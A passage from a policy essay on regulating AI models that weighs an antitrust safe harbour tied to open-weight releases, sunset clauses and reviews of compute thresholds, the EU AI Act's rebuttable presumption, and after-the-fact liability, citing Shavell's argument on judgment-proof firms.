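AI companies want to cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models, but competition law can punish agreements between rivals. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting companies cooperate without that risk if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

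This would replace a restriction on all open models with a test of each one, and give companies a reason to agree to be tested. The public would bear the risk that rivals use their meetings to reduce competition. A small developer with no need to cooperate with rivals would gain nothing, and a large one might prefer to keep its weights secret.

The safe harbour would not protect a developer from lawsuits over an altered copy of its model. Congress could add such protection for developers that pass agreed tests, but they would then have less reason to look for dangers that the tests missed.

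### Rules that expire or come up for review

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This makes them check whether K has fallen, though it doesn't lower K itself. If a school had adopted a ban in 2024 because nobody could reliably detect AI-written English, the ban would have looked much less necessary by late 2026.

Sunset clauses have had mixed results. In 1994 Congress banned some semi-automatic weapons, defined partly by features such as folding stocks, and the ban lapsed ten years later. The Patriot Act of 2001 set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Politics probably influenced both outcomes more than any measurement of how well the rules had worked.

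It is hard to choose how long a rule should last before the legislature must renew it. A compute threshold can become outdated within two or three years, so a ten-year term is much too long. With a one-year term, companies couldn't plan, and a deadlocked legislature might let a necessary rule lapse.

If nobody acts on a scheduled review, the rule stays in force, which makes a review safer in a deadlock but also easier to ignore. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's compute threshold but gives no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Any fixed threshold would still involve a trade-off, but reviewers could at least use current evidence.

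### Letting developers rebut the rule

The EU also treats its threshold as a rebuttable presumption. A model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", but a developer notifying the Commission can submit evidence that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

A presumption shifts much of the burden of gathering evidence from officials to the developer, who knows the model and probably has test results already. However, the developer can choose tests that favor its model, and a small laboratory may not be able to afford convincing evidence.

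Rebuttal works worst for people who lack the relevant information, such as a defendant under the PROTECT Act who only downloaded an image. The EU's rebuttable presumption is easier to accept because a developer who can't rebut it takes on extra duties but can still sell the model.

### Making people pay after harm

Liability spares harmless users the most, since they pay nothing. Courts act only after someone has suffered harm, when there is usually more evidence of who was dangerous. K may therefore fall sharply, although victims may still need years and expensive experts to prove what caused their losses.

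In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explains why this threat may be too weak. A company can't pay more than it owns, and some wrongdoers are never sued. Suppose a start-up worth $50 million has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A safety measure that costs $5 million and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm. But the company can lose at most $50 million, so the measure reduces its own expected loss by only $250,000, and it has little financial reason to pay for it.

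Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could demand the safety measure before covering the company. It would not help much with harms too large for any insurer to cover, or with attackers nobody can identify.

K stays high for a stranger who runs a downloaded model at home. No company checks that person's identity, an ordinary graphics card sends no signed reports, and a victim can sue only after the harm has happened and investigators have traced it. Waiting until then may be acceptable if the possible harm is a stolen password. For a possible epidemic, restricting the model before publication still has an advantage over these narrower rules, provided that the stranger can't download an equally capable model elsewhere.
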